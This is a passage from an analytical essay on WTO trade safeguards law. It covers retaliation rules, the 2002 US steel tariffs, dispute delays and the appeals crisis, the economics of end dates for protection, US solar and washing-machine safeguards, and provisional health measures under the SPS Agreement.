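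If the EU's steel measure were classified as a safeguard, the EU would probably lose the case. A new safeguard on the same steel is unlawful until June 2034, no matter how serious the injury or how good the evidence, and the EU did not investigate injury before adopting this measure. The Committee, which next meets in the week of 26 April 2027, cannot rule on the classification, so a government that wants a ruling will have to ask for a panel.

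## Retaliation, compensation and late rulings

Under Article 8 of the Agreement on Safeguards, a country that loses exports to a safeguard can ask for compensation and, failing that, raise its own tariffs on goods from the country that imposed it. It does not have to wait for a panel ruling to do either. Against most lawful safeguards, however, it can raise tariffs only after three years, so longer safeguards carry a greater risk of retaliation.

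### Compensation first, then retaliation

A government that wants to impose or extend a safeguard must first consult the main exporting countries and try to preserve the balance of trade benefits between them. The two sides may agree on any adequate form of compensation. If they reach no agreement within 30 days, the exporting country may suspend "substantially equivalent concessions", for example by charging extra duty on a similar amount of trade. It must do so within 90 days of the start of the safeguard, after giving 30 days' written notice to the Council for Trade in Goods, which can disapprove the suspension. The country imposing the safeguard can also ask the Committee on Safeguards to review whether the retaliation is equivalent.

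Article 8.3 bars retaliation for the first three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard complies with the agreement. If imports rose only relative to domestic production, as in Ukraine's car case, the bar does not apply.

Suppose the tile tariff that began in January 2027 costs one exporting country $100 million in sales every year. If the tariff lasts three years, the importing country's own exporters face no retaliation. If it lasts four years, they face one year of retaliation, and if it lasts eight, they face five. An extension also requires a new round of consultations on compensation. The retaliation would be somewhat less than $100 million a year, because the importing country has to loosen the tariff over time and retaliation may only match what the exporting country is still losing.

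The bar also weakens exporters in compensation talks. Sykes (2004) points out in *The Persistent Puzzles of Safeguards* that an exporting country that turns down a poor offer may get nothing for three years. Negotiators intended this because they wanted governments to use formal safeguards instead of export restraints.

Article 8 gives an exporter 90 days to retaliate but usually bars it from retaliating for three years. In practice, exporters notify the WTO early that they reserve the right to retaliate later. The bar applies only to safeguards that comply with the agreement, but the article does not specify who decides whether one does. If exporters could decide, the bar would restrain only those who thought the safeguard lawful, but if they have to wait for a ruling, an unlawful safeguard has the same protection from retaliation as a lawful one until the ruling arrives. A chapter summary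 in *WTO Agreement on Safeguards and Article XIX of GATT* describes a "natural tension" between Article 8.2 and the WTO's dispute procedure.

### The American steel tariffs of 2002

In June 2001 the US trade representative asked the USITC to investigate steel imports. Grossman and Sykes write in *United States* that the commission divided steel into 27 industries. It found that imports had caused or threatened serious injury in eight, found no such injury or threat in 15, and split evenly on the other four. President George W. Bush announced safeguards on 5 March 2002, and they took effect on 20 March.

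The White House's *Components of the President's Decision* (2002) lists tariffs of 30 per cent on most flat steel, tin mill products, and hot-rolled and cold-finished bar. The largest group of commissioners had recommended 20 per cent for flat steel and bar. The tariff was 15 per cent on rebar, welded tubes, and stainless bar and rod, 13 per cent on fittings and flanges, and 8 per cent on stainless wire. American mills could import 5.4 million short tons of slab, the semi-finished steel that they roll into sheet, before a 30 per cent duty applied. Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan were exempt, as were developing countries that supplied little steel.

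The USITC had recommended four years of protection. Bush chose three, and the White House said the relief was strong enough to make three appropriate. Three years is also the longest a lawful safeguard can be shielded from retaliation, so a fourth year would have exposed American exporters to it.

The White House's *Steel Products Proclamation* (2002) set the period at three years and one day, with lower tariffs in the second and third years. The extra day triggered a requirement for a mid-term report from the USITC, which American law imposes only when a safeguard's initial period exceeds three years, the same threshold as in Article 7.4.

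The EU complained to the WTO on 7 March, before the tariffs took effect. Japan, South Korea, China, Switzerland, Norway, New Zealand and Brazil also complained, and a single panel heard all eight complaints.

Meanwhile the EU prepared to retaliate. On 14 May 2002, 55 days after the tariffs began and so within the 90-day limit, it notified the WTO that it reserved the right to do so. In June its member states unanimously adopted a regulation imposing extra duties on American exports worth $2,243 million, according to an EU press release in Scoop's *EU welcomes termination of US steel safeguard* (2003). The duties would begin automatically five days after the WTO condemned the American tariffs. They ranged from 8 to 100 per cent and would raise up to €626 million, according to International Law Group's *Economic Sanctions*. In the regulation, the EU called the duties equivalent on the grounds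 that they would raise no more than the United States was charging on European steel.

On 11 July 2003, the panel ruled against all the American measures. The United States appealed a month later, and on 10 November the Appellate Body upheld much of the ruling. According to *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel*, an analysis from the American Society of International Law, the Appellate Body did not decide whether the USITC had shown that imports caused the injury, because it considered the other violations sufficient.

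Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December, effective the next day. WTO members did not formally adopt the ruling until 10 December, so the European duties never started.

The White House's *Proclamation 7741* ended the tariffs on the grounds that changed economic circumstances had made the safeguard less effective. It relies on the mid-term report that the USITC had delivered on 19 September and does not mention the WTO. In his *Statement on the Decision To Terminate Temporary Safeguards* (2003), Bush described the tariffs as a chance for the industry to adjust and said they had achieved their purpose. But he kept them for eleven weeks after receiving the report and withdrew them six days before the ruling became final. In the weeks after the appeal ruling, according to ASIL, his government was still looking for a compromise that would keep some protection. The threat of retaliation therefore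 probably explains the timing better than the state of the steel market does.

Exporters stopped facing the tariffs more than fifteen months early, which is a success for the system. The EU also ended its own steel safeguard, which it had adopted in March 2002 in case steel shut out of the United States was sent to Europe instead.

But the unlawful tariffs had been in force for 20 and a half months, or 21 counting from the announcement, including the whole first year, when the rates were highest. The proclamation ended the duties from 5 December, but the importers who had paid them got no refund, and the foreign mills got nothing for the sales they had missed. The refund rule in Article 6 covers only provisional measures, and WTO rulings normally require a government to change its future conduct, not to make up for past losses.

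### How long rulings take and how often governments lose

According to the European Commission's dates, the panel in the American steel case reported 16 months after the EU complained, and the appeal brought the total to 20 months. In Turkey's case against the European steel safeguard, the panel alone took 25 months. Exporters often wait before they complain, so importing countries usually get more than these periods of protection.

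| Measure | Took effect | Panel report | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| American steel | March 2002 | July 2003 | 16 |
| Ukrainian cars | April 2013 | June 2015 | 26 |
| Indonesian galvalume | July 2014 | August 2017 | 37 |
| American solar | February 2018 | September 2021 | 43 |
| European steel | July 2018 | April 2022 | 45 |

Five cases are too few for a reliable average, and the Indonesian duty turned out not to be a safeguard. But three of the five reports came after the three-year mark, when the bar on retaliation in Article 8.3 would have ended even if the measure complied with the agreement.

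A losing government also gets time to comply, about eight and a half months in the European steel case. So even if exporters complain on the first day, a government that imposes an unlawful safeguard can expect two to three years of protection before it has to change anything, by which time a three-year safeguard could be nearly over.

Governments have lost most of the cases that exporters brought. Sykes wrote in 2004 that the Appellate Body had ruled against every safeguard it had reviewed. Zhou and Fang (2023), in *'Unforeseen Developments' Before and After US*, reviewed the disputes from 1995 to 2022 and found that every government except the United States, in the solar case of 2021, had failed to show that the rise in imports resulted from unforeseen developments.

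Many safeguards never reach a panel, and exporters presumably challenge the ones that matter most to them and look legally weakest, so these results do not mean that nearly all safeguards are unlawful. But a government whose safeguard is important enough to provoke a complaint should expect to lose.

### Are lawful safeguards nearly impossible?

Alan Sykes, an American law professor, blames the rules and the judges more than the governments. In *The Safeguards Mess* (2003) and the 2004 article, he argued that no government could rely on a safeguard surviving a challenge. He objects that negotiators meant to revive temporary, disciplined protection and that the case law has frustrated that aim. He takes no position on whether safeguards are good policy.

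Part of his argument concerns the words "unforeseen developments" in Article XIX, which made sense in 1947, when governments had just cut tariffs and expected another organisation to replace the GATT within a few years. An unforeseen development was something the negotiators had not expected when they made those cuts. After decades and several negotiating rounds, it is unclear whose expectations count, or from what date. Governments had largely stopped applying the condition, American law did not contain it, and the Agreement on Safeguards does not mention it.

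The Appellate Body nevertheless revived the requirement of unforeseen developments in its first safeguard cases, on South Korean dairy products and Argentine footwear. It reasoned that Article XIX still applied alongside the new agreement and that it could not treat part of the text as meaningless. In 2001 it added that a government must demonstrate the unforeseen developments before applying a safeguard. Authorities that had never examined the question, because their national laws did not require it, were bound to lose.

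Sykes's other main objection is about causation. Suppose a country buys 100 million tiles a year, of which its own factories make 60 million. Gas becomes more expensive at home, so those factories cut production to 45 million, and imports rise from 40 million to 55 million to fill the gap. Imports have risen and the industry has shrunk, but expensive gas caused both. The investigating authority must still separate the harm done by imports from the harm done by expensive gas. Sykes calls this logically impossible, because the quantity of imports itself results from costs, demand and prices.

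The USITC has mostly dealt with the problem by looking for correlation. If imports rose while the industry declined, commissioners tend to find that imports were responsible. A few commissioners have asked a better question, whether foreign suppliers had become willing to sell more at a given price. In the tile example they had not, so a safeguard would not be justified. Sykes accepts that this approach makes economic sense but doubts that the law requires it. The approach would have ruled out the American safeguard on felt hats, for instance, because the cause there was a change in demand.

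Zhou and Fang give the best reply on unforeseen developments. They find that the negotiators of the 1990s hardly discussed the condition, so its absence from the agreement does not prove that they meant to abolish it. Article 11 of the agreement also requires emergency action to conform with Article XIX. They consider the test demanding but reasonable. An authority has to show that something unexpected happened and that it was logically connected to the rise in imports. On this account, governments lost because they explained themselves badly. After the 2022 steel ruling, the EU gave better reasons and left its quotas unchanged, which suggests that governments can meet the test with a better explanation.

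However, they think the solar panel was far too lenient with the United States and that the next two panels rightly returned to the stricter standard. By their own account, no government had yet passed the test in the form they defend. This is a difficulty for their reply, which also does not address the causation problem, the stronger half of Sykes's case.

The consequences are harder to establish than the legal flaws. Hoekman and Mavroidis (2023), in *Reassessing the safeguards mess*, argue that erratic rulings pushed governments towards more discriminatory protection and led the United States back to the managed trade that the agreement was supposed to end. That is plausible, but governments already strongly preferred anti-dumping duties to safeguards before 1995, when none of these rulings existed. Bown argued in 2002 that safeguards would stay unpopular until governments also reformed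 the anti-dumping rules and the dispute procedure.

Safeguards can still be useful to a government that is almost certain to lose a dispute over them. If it loses after two years and withdraws the measure without repaying anyone, it has still given its industry two years of protection. The rise in investigations to at least 25 in 2026 suggests that the case law does not much deter many governments, although the lack of a working appeals system may also have made them less worried about it.

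### Appeals since 2019

The safeguard rulings contributed to the collapse of that system. *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity* (Goldstein and Sykes, 2025) counts them among the decisions that turned the United States against the Appellate Body, along with rulings on anti-dumping calculations and on Chinese state-owned companies. The United States blocked new appointments until too few members remained to hear appeals. *Malaysia joins MPIA amid heightened trade turbulence* (Kanth, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the United States rejected, for the 87th time, a proposal from 130 countries to fill the seven vacancies. That December, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expected the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years.

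Panels still hear cases, but the loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot decide cases. The panel's report then joins what *Appeals After the Appellate Body* (2024) calls a "long, stationary, and growing" queue, and the winner cannot enforce it. The possibility of such an appeal may also discourage complaints. Members brought fewer disputes in 2022 than in any earlier year, and Bown and Mavroidis, in *Things Have Changed* (2024), think this possibility must have played a part.

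Some members have agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. A group of 47 WTO members notified it in April 2020, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), a statement the participants made in March, lists 34 participants, counting the EU as one. The list includes China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Brazil, but not the United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea or Turkey.

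The MPIA applies only if both sides of a dispute belong to it. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* counted 21 safeguard investigations by June 2026. Seven were by MPIA participants: two each by Canada and the Philippines, and one each by Australia, the EU and New Zealand. The other 14 were by countries outside it, including four by Madagascar and three by Turkey. If those countries impose safeguards and lose before a panel, they can still block the result. *A Sudden Surge* also notes that MPIA arbitrators have reconsidered one part of the anti-dumping case law and might do the same for safeguards.

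It is doubtful that the 2002 steel case would end the same way today. The United States could appeal the panel report, and no final ruling would follow, so European duties that depended on one would never begin. The EU would have to decide for itself that the tariffs were unlawful, as it did when it invoked the safeguard rules against the American national-security tariffs in 2018, or wait for the three-year period in Article 8.3 to end. That time limit matters more than it used to, because waiting for it to end is the only route to retaliation that needs neither a ruling nor a disputed judgment about compliance.

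### The unused right against European steel

Exporting countries could take that route against the European steel safeguard. Three years had passed by July 2021, or by February 2022 counting from the definitive measure, and the safeguard continued until June 2026. Crochet and Zhou wrote in autumn 2025 that many countries had reserved the right to retaliate, but "it seems" none had used it.

That is probably correct, though their post does not document it. Countries must notify the WTO when they propose to suspend concessions, so its records can show who reserved the right. A notification does not show whether customs officers charged the duties. Confirming that nobody did would mean checking each supplying country's tariff notices. The observation also predates the safeguard's last eight months.

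If it is right, the EU faced no retaliation for the later years of its safeguard, which it extended twice, so the penalty for long measures did not work in the largest recent case. The measure's design may be part of the reason. Importers could bring in roughly the usual amount of steel without extra duty, which limited the losses a supplying country could claim. A country that retaliated would also have raised prices for its own buyers and put at risk its relations with the officials who managed its quota. In 2002, by contrast, the threat of retaliation came from the EU, a market that American exporters could not easily replace.

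Crochet and Zhou infer that suppliers are unlikely to retaliate against the EU's new 50 per cent duty either, because Article XXVIII leaves them less choice of targets than Article 8 did.

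## Whether a fixed end date makes industries adjust

A safeguard's end date should put pressure on the protected firms, as retaliation does on the government that imposed it. The firms know they will face imports again and can use the time to cut costs or move into another business. This works only if they believe protection will end on that date, and economists have given several reasons why they might not. The American safeguards on solar panels and washing machines show how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a deadline made any difference.

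### Why firms might not believe the deadline

Suppose a government protects its tile makers for four years and announces that it will then open the market. If the tile makers spend nothing on new kilns, the government has to choose in the fourth year between letting the factories close and extending the protection, and it may well prefer to extend it. The tile makers can work this out at the start. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because it is the government's best plan when announced but no longer its best when the deadline arrives.

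*Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game* (Matsuyama, 1990) models the threat to end protection as a game with no last round between a government and one firm. In one equilibrium, the threat makes the firm invest, and the result is optimal temporary protection. But this equilibrium is not "renegotiation-proof", because if the firm missed its deadline, both sides would do better by dropping the threat and starting again. Since both know this, the threat is hard to believe.

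Aaron Tornell argued in 1991 that a firm may underinvest on purpose, because investment lowers its costs but also weakens its case for more protection. If the protection it would lose is worth more than the savings from further investment, the firm will stop investing too soon.

The same problem can arise when a government means well. *Discretionary Trade Policy and Excessive Protection* (Staiger and Tabellini, 1987) models a government that wants to help people who lose income when imports become cheaper. In the model, a tariff redistributes more income if nobody expected it. Workers who expect it stay in the threatened industry, or even move into it, so there are more people to protect when the shock comes. The government ends up with more protection than it would have chosen if it could have committed to a policy in advance.

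In *Rules versus Discretion in Trade Policy*, Staiger and Tabellini (1991) found some evidence that the degree of discretion a government has measurably affects its trade policy. They compared American decisions under the escape clause with decisions about which products to exclude from the general tariff cuts of the Tokyo Round, where the government had much less opportunity to change its mind later.

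*Time-Consistent Protection with Learning by Doing* (Miravete) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its model, firms' costs fall as they gain experience, and this is enough to overcome the government's inability to commit. An industry that improves by producing doesn't need a threat to make it invest. The model probably fits a young industry better than steelmaking, where improvement often means paying for a new furnace.

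The Agreement on Safeguards lets a government commit itself to ending protection. The government can extend a measure past the fourth year if its own investigating authority makes the required findings, but extending it past the eighth would break the treaty. A fixed date also has an advantage over a test of whether the industry is ready, because it doesn't depend on what firms say. Firms know their own costs better than the government does, and those that want to stay protected have a reason to say they need more time. The drawback is that protection also ends for an industry that really did need another year.

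### A worked example

Suppose modernizing costs a firm 100. The firm earns 40 a year under protection whether or not it has modernized, but without protection it earns 40 a year only if it has modernized, and otherwise nothing. It plans as far as four years after protection is due to end.

If protection is certain to end, modernizing earns the firm 40 a year for four years that it would otherwise lose. The total of 160 exceeds the 100 it spends, so the firm modernizes. If protection is certain to continue, modernizing earns nothing extra and would waste the 100.

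Now suppose firms that have not modernized get their protection renewed with probability *p*. The expected gain from modernizing is 160 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds 100 only if *p* is below 0.375. A firm that sees an even chance of renewal will keep its old plant, even though it knows it may lose everything.

The result also depends on how far ahead the firm looks. In the second column below, the firm looks eight years past the deadline instead of four, and any renewal lasts all eight.

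| Chance of renewal | Net gain from modernizing, four years | Net gain from modernizing, eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 220 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 140 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.75 | −60 | −20 |
| 1 | −100 | −100 |

Over eight years, the firm modernizes if the chance of renewal is below about 0.69. This is an argument for a long waiting period between safeguards, because a firm that is unprepared at the deadline has more to lose if a new safeguard cannot follow for eight years.

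Loosening a measure in steps may encourage adjustment even more than the deadline does. Suppose the tariff falls each year, so that an unmodernized firm earns 40, 30, 20 and 10 in the four years of protection. A firm that modernizes at the start earns 60 more over those years. If the government then renews protection at the final, lowest level, which is the most that Article 7.4 allows, the unmodernized firm continues to earn 10 a year and the modernized firm's advantage grows by another 120. Modernizing therefore brings in an extra 180 for an outlay of 100, even when renewal is certain. Steps as small as those in the American solar extension, a quarter of a percentage point a year, would have almost no effect.

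The example leaves out interest, which would lead even a firm that believed in the deadline to put off spending the 100 until shortly before it. A fixed date without loosening therefore tends to produce late adjustment. The example also assumes that modernizing is worth its cost. If it cost 200, the firm would run its old plant until protection ended and then close, and no deadline could change that. Economists would also count the closure as adjustment, though the firm's workers and their representatives in parliament might not.

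The relevant *p* is the chance of any protection, whether or not it is called a safeguard. A steelmaker that is sure its safeguard will end in the eighth year, but expects a permanent tariff to replace it, has no more reason to modernize than one that expects the safeguard to continue.

### Why escape has to cost something

A deadline limits how long a government can use the safeguard clause. The argument for limiting how often it can do so is different, and is more about governments than firms.

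*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that governments do best to agree in advance on a moderate penalty for using an escape clause. Political leaders cannot foresee how strongly their own industries will demand protection, and the clause lets them yield to that pressure without breaking the treaty. Without a penalty, governments would use the clause all the time and the treaty would achieve little, but if the penalty were too severe, a government under strong pressure would break the treaty instead. Accepting the penalty also shows that a government intends to return to the rules.

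The model also implies that governments will use less burdensome forms of escape more often. That matches what they did before 1995, when they imposed hundreds of anti-dumping duties and hardly any safeguards. If the model is right, the ban on retaliation in a safeguard's first three years looks like a risky concession. Bown and Crowley point out that dropping compensation may lead a country to impose a safeguard it would not otherwise have imposed. Among the 150 cases under the old GATT, they count only 11 in which an exporting country cited its right to retaliate or formally appealed for it. Many economists nevertheless think the threat alone deterred governments from using the safeguard clause.

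The waiting period can help deter governments from overusing the safeguard clause, as the trade economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger argued in 2005. Other countries can see that a government is under pressure from an industry, but they cannot verify how much. If governments could use the clause without consequence, they would all say the pressure was severe. A government that has to wait before using the clause again will save it for when it needs it most.

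Suppose pressure is heavy in half of all years and light in the rest. Using the clause is worth 30 to the government in a heavy year and 5 in a light one. The government may not use it two years in a row. In a light year, using it would gain 5 now but give up an even chance of gaining 30 next year, so the government waits. In a heavy year, it uses the clause and gains 30. The limit therefore keeps the clause for heavy years without anyone having to check whether the pressure was real.

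Bagwell and Staiger's model allows any level of pressure, but the logic is the same. A government uses the clause only when pressure is above the level at which the benefit of a higher tariff today equals the value of keeping the option for later. They proved that this arrangement can leave governments better off than a single fixed tariff ceiling. The proof assumes that governments care enough about the future, that the higher tariff is only slightly above the normal ceiling, and that pressure is about equally likely to take any value in its range.

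Safeguards fit these conditions imperfectly. Ministers may care little about a waiting period that will bind their successors. In the model, governments face new pressure in each period, whereas steel overcapacity has lasted for years. A government that expects the same pressure next year gains nothing by saving the safeguard clause for later. An industry that knows severe pressure will trigger the clause also has a reason to lobby harder, which the model leaves out because it treats pressure as independent of what the industry does. Even if the argument is right, it explains why governments might use safeguards less often but does not show that the protected firms adjust.

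### Solar panels after eight years of protection

American law requires the USITC to evaluate a safeguard within 180 days after it ends, particularly whether it helped the industry adjust to import competition. The commission delivered its solar evaluation on 5 August 2026, 180 days after the tariff expired. In its news release (USITC, 2026), the commission mentions its earlier finding that the industry was adjusting, which supported the 2022 extension, but does not announce a new finding.

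The USITC asked American producers how much the safeguard had mattered to them and whether they could compete without it, but withheld all their answers as confidential. It also withheld the amounts for the industry's output, capacity and employment, but published whether they rose or fell. Between 2023 and 2025, capacity and production rose for both cells and panels, and producers used a larger share of their capacity. Their share of the American market and their number of production workers also grew. Sales rose, but operating results got worse.

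The import figures are public, and they changed remarkably in two years.

| American imports of solar cells and panels | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 55.7 GW | 55.7 GW | 33.3 GW |
| Cells | 3.9 GW | 14.4 GW | 21.7 GW |
| Cells and panels from Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam | 38.9 GW | 49.0 GW | 15.7 GW |
| Cells and panels from Indonesia and Laos | 0.6 GW | 4.0 GW | 29.7 GW |
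| Average value of a kilowatt of panels | $347 | $281 | $226 |

American factories were assembling more panels. Cell imports grew more than fivefold, and American cell makers still raised their share of the cell market. It is hard to credit the safeguard with this growth. The panel tariff fell by only half a percentage point over these years, from 14.5 to 14 per cent. The move from Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam to Indonesia and Laos fits the anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties of June 2025 much better than the safeguard, since those duties applied to the first three countries but not the other two. Panel prices fell by 35 per cent even with duties included, so the tariff did not stop panels from getting much cheaper.

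Subsidies are the most obvious other cause of the growth. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits for making solar equipment in the United States. According to International Trade Today's *ITC* (2024), Hanwha argued that this law would drive every decision to build a cell factory and that the import quota on cells had no effect on those decisions. Hanwha was one of the firms that had asked for the safeguard to be extended, but it also wanted to import more cells, so it had a reason to play down the quota.

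The timing supports its view, though. Cell production and capacity fell between 2016 and 2019, and by 2019 every producer except Panasonic had stopped making cells, according to PV Tech's *Trump solar tariffs failing to kickstart US upstream turnaround, review finds*. One commissioner, Jason Kearns, thought the quota was partly to blame, because it let in 2.5 gigawatts of cells a year without the tariff when the commission had recommended one gigawatt. AJOT's *US solar manufacturing climbed during tariffs trade panel finds* reported that, according to the 2024 mid-term review, panel output and jobs had generally grown since 2017, but nobody had made cells in the United States since the 2022 extension.

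By then, companies had announced or were considering at least 11 cell factories, which they planned to open between late 2024 and 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *USITC's Midterm Crystalline Silicon Solar PV Industry Report*. These dates fall just before the safeguard's end, which could support the case for deadlines. But they also fall a few years after the subsidies began, about as long as it takes to plan and build a factory, and the earlier deadline in February 2022 had not led to any cell factories.

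The 2024 review also described an industry that no longer needed protection as one that was profitable, produced more, offered a wider range of products and could buy materials such as polysilicon, wafers and glass domestically. By 2025 production had grown, but operating results were worse than in 2023. In August 2026 American factories could make about 11 gigawatts of cells and more than 60 gigawatts of panels a year, according to PV Tech's *Importing solar modules to US ‘no longer makes sense’ under Section 232*. Eight years of protection had helped to build, or at least had not prevented, a large assembly industry that still depended on imported cells.

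### Washing machines

The American safeguard on large washing machines began on the same day as the solar tariff, 7 February 2018, and ended after five years. In some ways it is a better test than the solar tariff, because washing machines had no equivalent of the solar subsidies. Whirlpool, an American manufacturer, had asked for protection, complaining mostly about two South Korean companies, LG and Samsung. In the first year importers paid a tariff of 20 per cent on the first 1.2 million machines and 50 per cent on the rest. By the third year the rates had fallen to 16 and 40 per cent.

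USITC's *Large Residential Washers* (2023) found that imports fell sharply and that the domestic industry gained market share and improved its financial results. But most of the improvement came from LG and Samsung, which had joined the domestic industry by opening factories in the United States. Their production, sales and employment rose. Production, market share and employment fell between 2018 and 2022 at the established US producers, Whirlpool, GE Appliances and Alliance, although Whirlpool and GE reported progress on some of the goals in the adjustment plans they had given the commission. For the industry as a whole, the share of capacity in use fell and labour costs per machine rose, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *ITC assesses effectiveness of safeguard measure on washers*.

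The safeguard therefore protected the American incumbents from imports, but their rivals began to compete with them from factories inside the country. President Trump had named this as an aim in his report to Congress. LG and Samsung announced their factories in 2017, before the tariff existed, so the safeguard may only have pushed them to follow through on existing plans.

The end date probably didn't encourage LG and Samsung to build their factories either. A factory lasts for decades, and avoiding a three-year tariff is a weak reason to build one. If the tariff did influence them, they presumably thought that protection might last longer or come back. When firms believe an end date, protected firms have a reason to adjust quickly, but foreign firms also have a reason to wait for the tariff to expire.

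The best-designed study of the 2018 washing machine tariff, *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy* (Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot, 2020), compared its effect on prices with that of the anti-dumping duties the United States had put on South Korean machines in 2012 and Chinese machines in 2016. The earlier duties barely raised prices, because the companies moved production to other exporting countries. The 2018 tariff covered nearly every country, and washing machine prices rose by almost 12 per cent. Dryer prices rose by as much, although the tariff did not cover dryers. Shops often sell the two as a pair, so a seller can recover the cost of a tariff on one by charging more for both.

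That comparison involves the same product and many of the same companies under two kinds of protection, only one of which had a maximum duration. But the two also covered different sets of countries, which seems to explain the results. The study gives a good estimate of what buyers paid for protection, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an end date.

### How often protection really ends

A firm can base its guess of *p* on what governments have done before. The United States extended both safeguards it introduced in February 2018, and the EU extended its steel safeguard twice. The United States ended its 2002 steel safeguard early, but after losing a dispute and facing a threat of retaliation. These large, much-discussed cases don't establish a renewal rate, because many smaller safeguards may have expired after their first period. But they do suggest that an industry with enough influence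 to obtain a prominent safeguard has a good chance of keeping it past the first deadline.

Both industries still had protection after the eight-year limit, so firms that doubted in 2022 that it would end would have been right. European steelmakers got higher tariffs the day after the limit. American solar producers already had duties against several of their main competitors, and on 6 August 2026, the day after the commission delivered its evaluation, President Trump signed a proclamation setting minimum import prices and a further tariff from 4 December, according to SMM's *US Finalizes Section 232 Measures on Polysilicon* (2026).

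Industries have even more reason to doubt that anti-dumping duties will end, because these duties have no fixed end date. A government has to review each duty after five years, and can keep it if dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur without it. An industry that is still weak therefore has a better case for renewal than one that has modernized. In the worked example, this raises *p* for the firms that have not invested. The safeguard rules at least require the authority to find evidence of adjustment before it extends a measure.

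The washing-machine duties show that the reviews can either end a duty or extend it. In 2019 the United States revoked its anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on South Korean machines after the USITC found against keeping them, but it continued the anti-dumping duty on Mexican machines, which dated from February 2013. In August 2022 it also continued its 2017 duty on Chinese machines. The Mexican duty was ten years old when the safeguard ended in February 2023.

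There is a reasonable case for setting no maximum length for anti-dumping duties. If a duty ended on a fixed date, foreign companies could wait until then and start selling at unfairly low prices again. They can also reduce the duty by raising their prices, whereas raising prices does not shorten a safeguard. But under either measure, the protected firms face the same question of whether they will still be protected if they do not change.

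American solar makers have had both a safeguard and duties on Chinese cells. The duties began in 2012, before the safeguard, and have outlasted it. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Solar imports from India, Indonesia, Laos injured US manufacturers* that the USITC found in October 2026 that imports from those three countries had injured the industry, which allowed duties on them too. Indonesia and Laos alone supplied more than half of American solar imports in 2025. If the new duties take effect, they will cover far more imports than the duties on China do, and American producers will have five years before the first review.

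## Provisional health measures, which have no fixed maximum

WTO law sets no maximum length for import restrictions that a government imposes because goods may be dangerous, before scientists know whether they are. The government must use the time to find out. A safeguard, by contrast, has a deadline, which is meant to make the protected firms use their time well.

The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), which took effect with the WTO in 1995, governs measures against pests, diseases, contaminated food and similar risks to people, animals and plants. A government normally has to base such a measure on an assessment of the risk (Article 5.1) and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence (Article 2.2). A measure that meets those requirements can stay in place indefinitely. Article 5.7 applies when there is some evidence of danger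 but too little for a proper assessment.

### Four conditions and no number of days

Suppose a laboratory finds an unfamiliar toxin in imported nuts. One experiment on rats suggests liver damage, but nobody knows what dose would harm a person. The importing country may ban the nuts under Article 5.7 if it meets four conditions, which the WTO's Appellate Body set out in its 1999 report on *Japan – Agricultural Products II*:

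1. The scientific evidence is insufficient, meaning that it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk.
2. The government bases the ban on the relevant information it does have, here the rat experiment.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the ban "within a reasonable period of time".

The country must meet the first two conditions to impose the ban and the other two to keep it. If it fails any of the four, Article 5.7 does not protect the ban.

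The agreement does not explain why it sets no fixed number of days. The Appellate Body held that a reasonable period depends on the case, including how difficult the missing information is to obtain and what kind of measure the government has taken. A single limit would not suit every case. A laboratory might learn within a season whether a fumigant kills moths in a new variety of apple, but it could take decades to learn whether small doses of a hormone cause cancer.

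That cannot be the whole explanation, because industries also recover at different speeds and governments still agreed on a maximum of eight years for safeguards. The consequences of stopping too early probably matter more. An industry shrinks if a safeguard ends too soon, but people may die if a health measure does, and few governments would sign a treaty that forced them to allow imports of food they still had reason to think was poisonous.

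### Japan's tests on fruit

Japan banned imports of apples, cherries, walnuts and five other products that can carry the codling moth, a fruit pest. An exporting country could get the ban lifted for a product by proving that a treatment, typically fumigation and cold storage, was effective. It then had to run further tests for each additional variety of that product.

The United States argued that no evidence showed that variety mattered. Japan defended the tests partly as a provisional measure. The United States replied that a measure introduced 48 years earlier "could hardly be called 'provisional'" (quoted in Lang, 2008, *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*).

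The Appellate Body counted only from 1 January 1995, when the duty to review began, so Japan had had about four years. The European Union, a third party in the case, argued that four years could be reasonable. The Appellate Body ruled that Japan had taken too long, because the panel had found that the missing information would be relatively easy to collect. The Appellate Body did not specify an acceptable period, so later governments know which factors count but not how long a review may take.

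In addition, none of the information Japan had collected addressed whether differences between varieties changed how well the treatment worked. Article 5.7 requires a government to seek information on the question its restriction depends on. A government that runs sensible experiments on that question and learns little has still complied.

Dr Ducom, one of the panel's experts, wrote that Japan's case for testing each variety was not based on scientific data, but that it was no more scientific to assume one treatment would work for every variety. He regretted that there had been no research programme to settle the question. Japan had the duty to start one, but it had little reason to hurry while its tests kept foreign fruit out.

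Lang objects to the penalty for failing to do research. In his view, the first sentence of Article 5.7 gives governments a right to act on limited evidence, and the second adds separate duties to research and review. He argues that a government that neglects those duties should have to carry them out, but should not lose the measure. If it did lose the measure, consumers in the nut example would be exposed to a possible toxin because their health ministry had been lazy.

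This is a serious point, but under Lang's remedy, a government that wanted to keep the nuts out for other reasons could do no research until it lost a dispute, then begin, and keep the ban throughout. Under the Appellate Body's reading, that government would risk losing the ban. The danger to consumers is also smaller than it looks, because a government that loses a WTO dispute is given time to comply and could use it to do the research.

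### When sufficient evidence becomes insufficient

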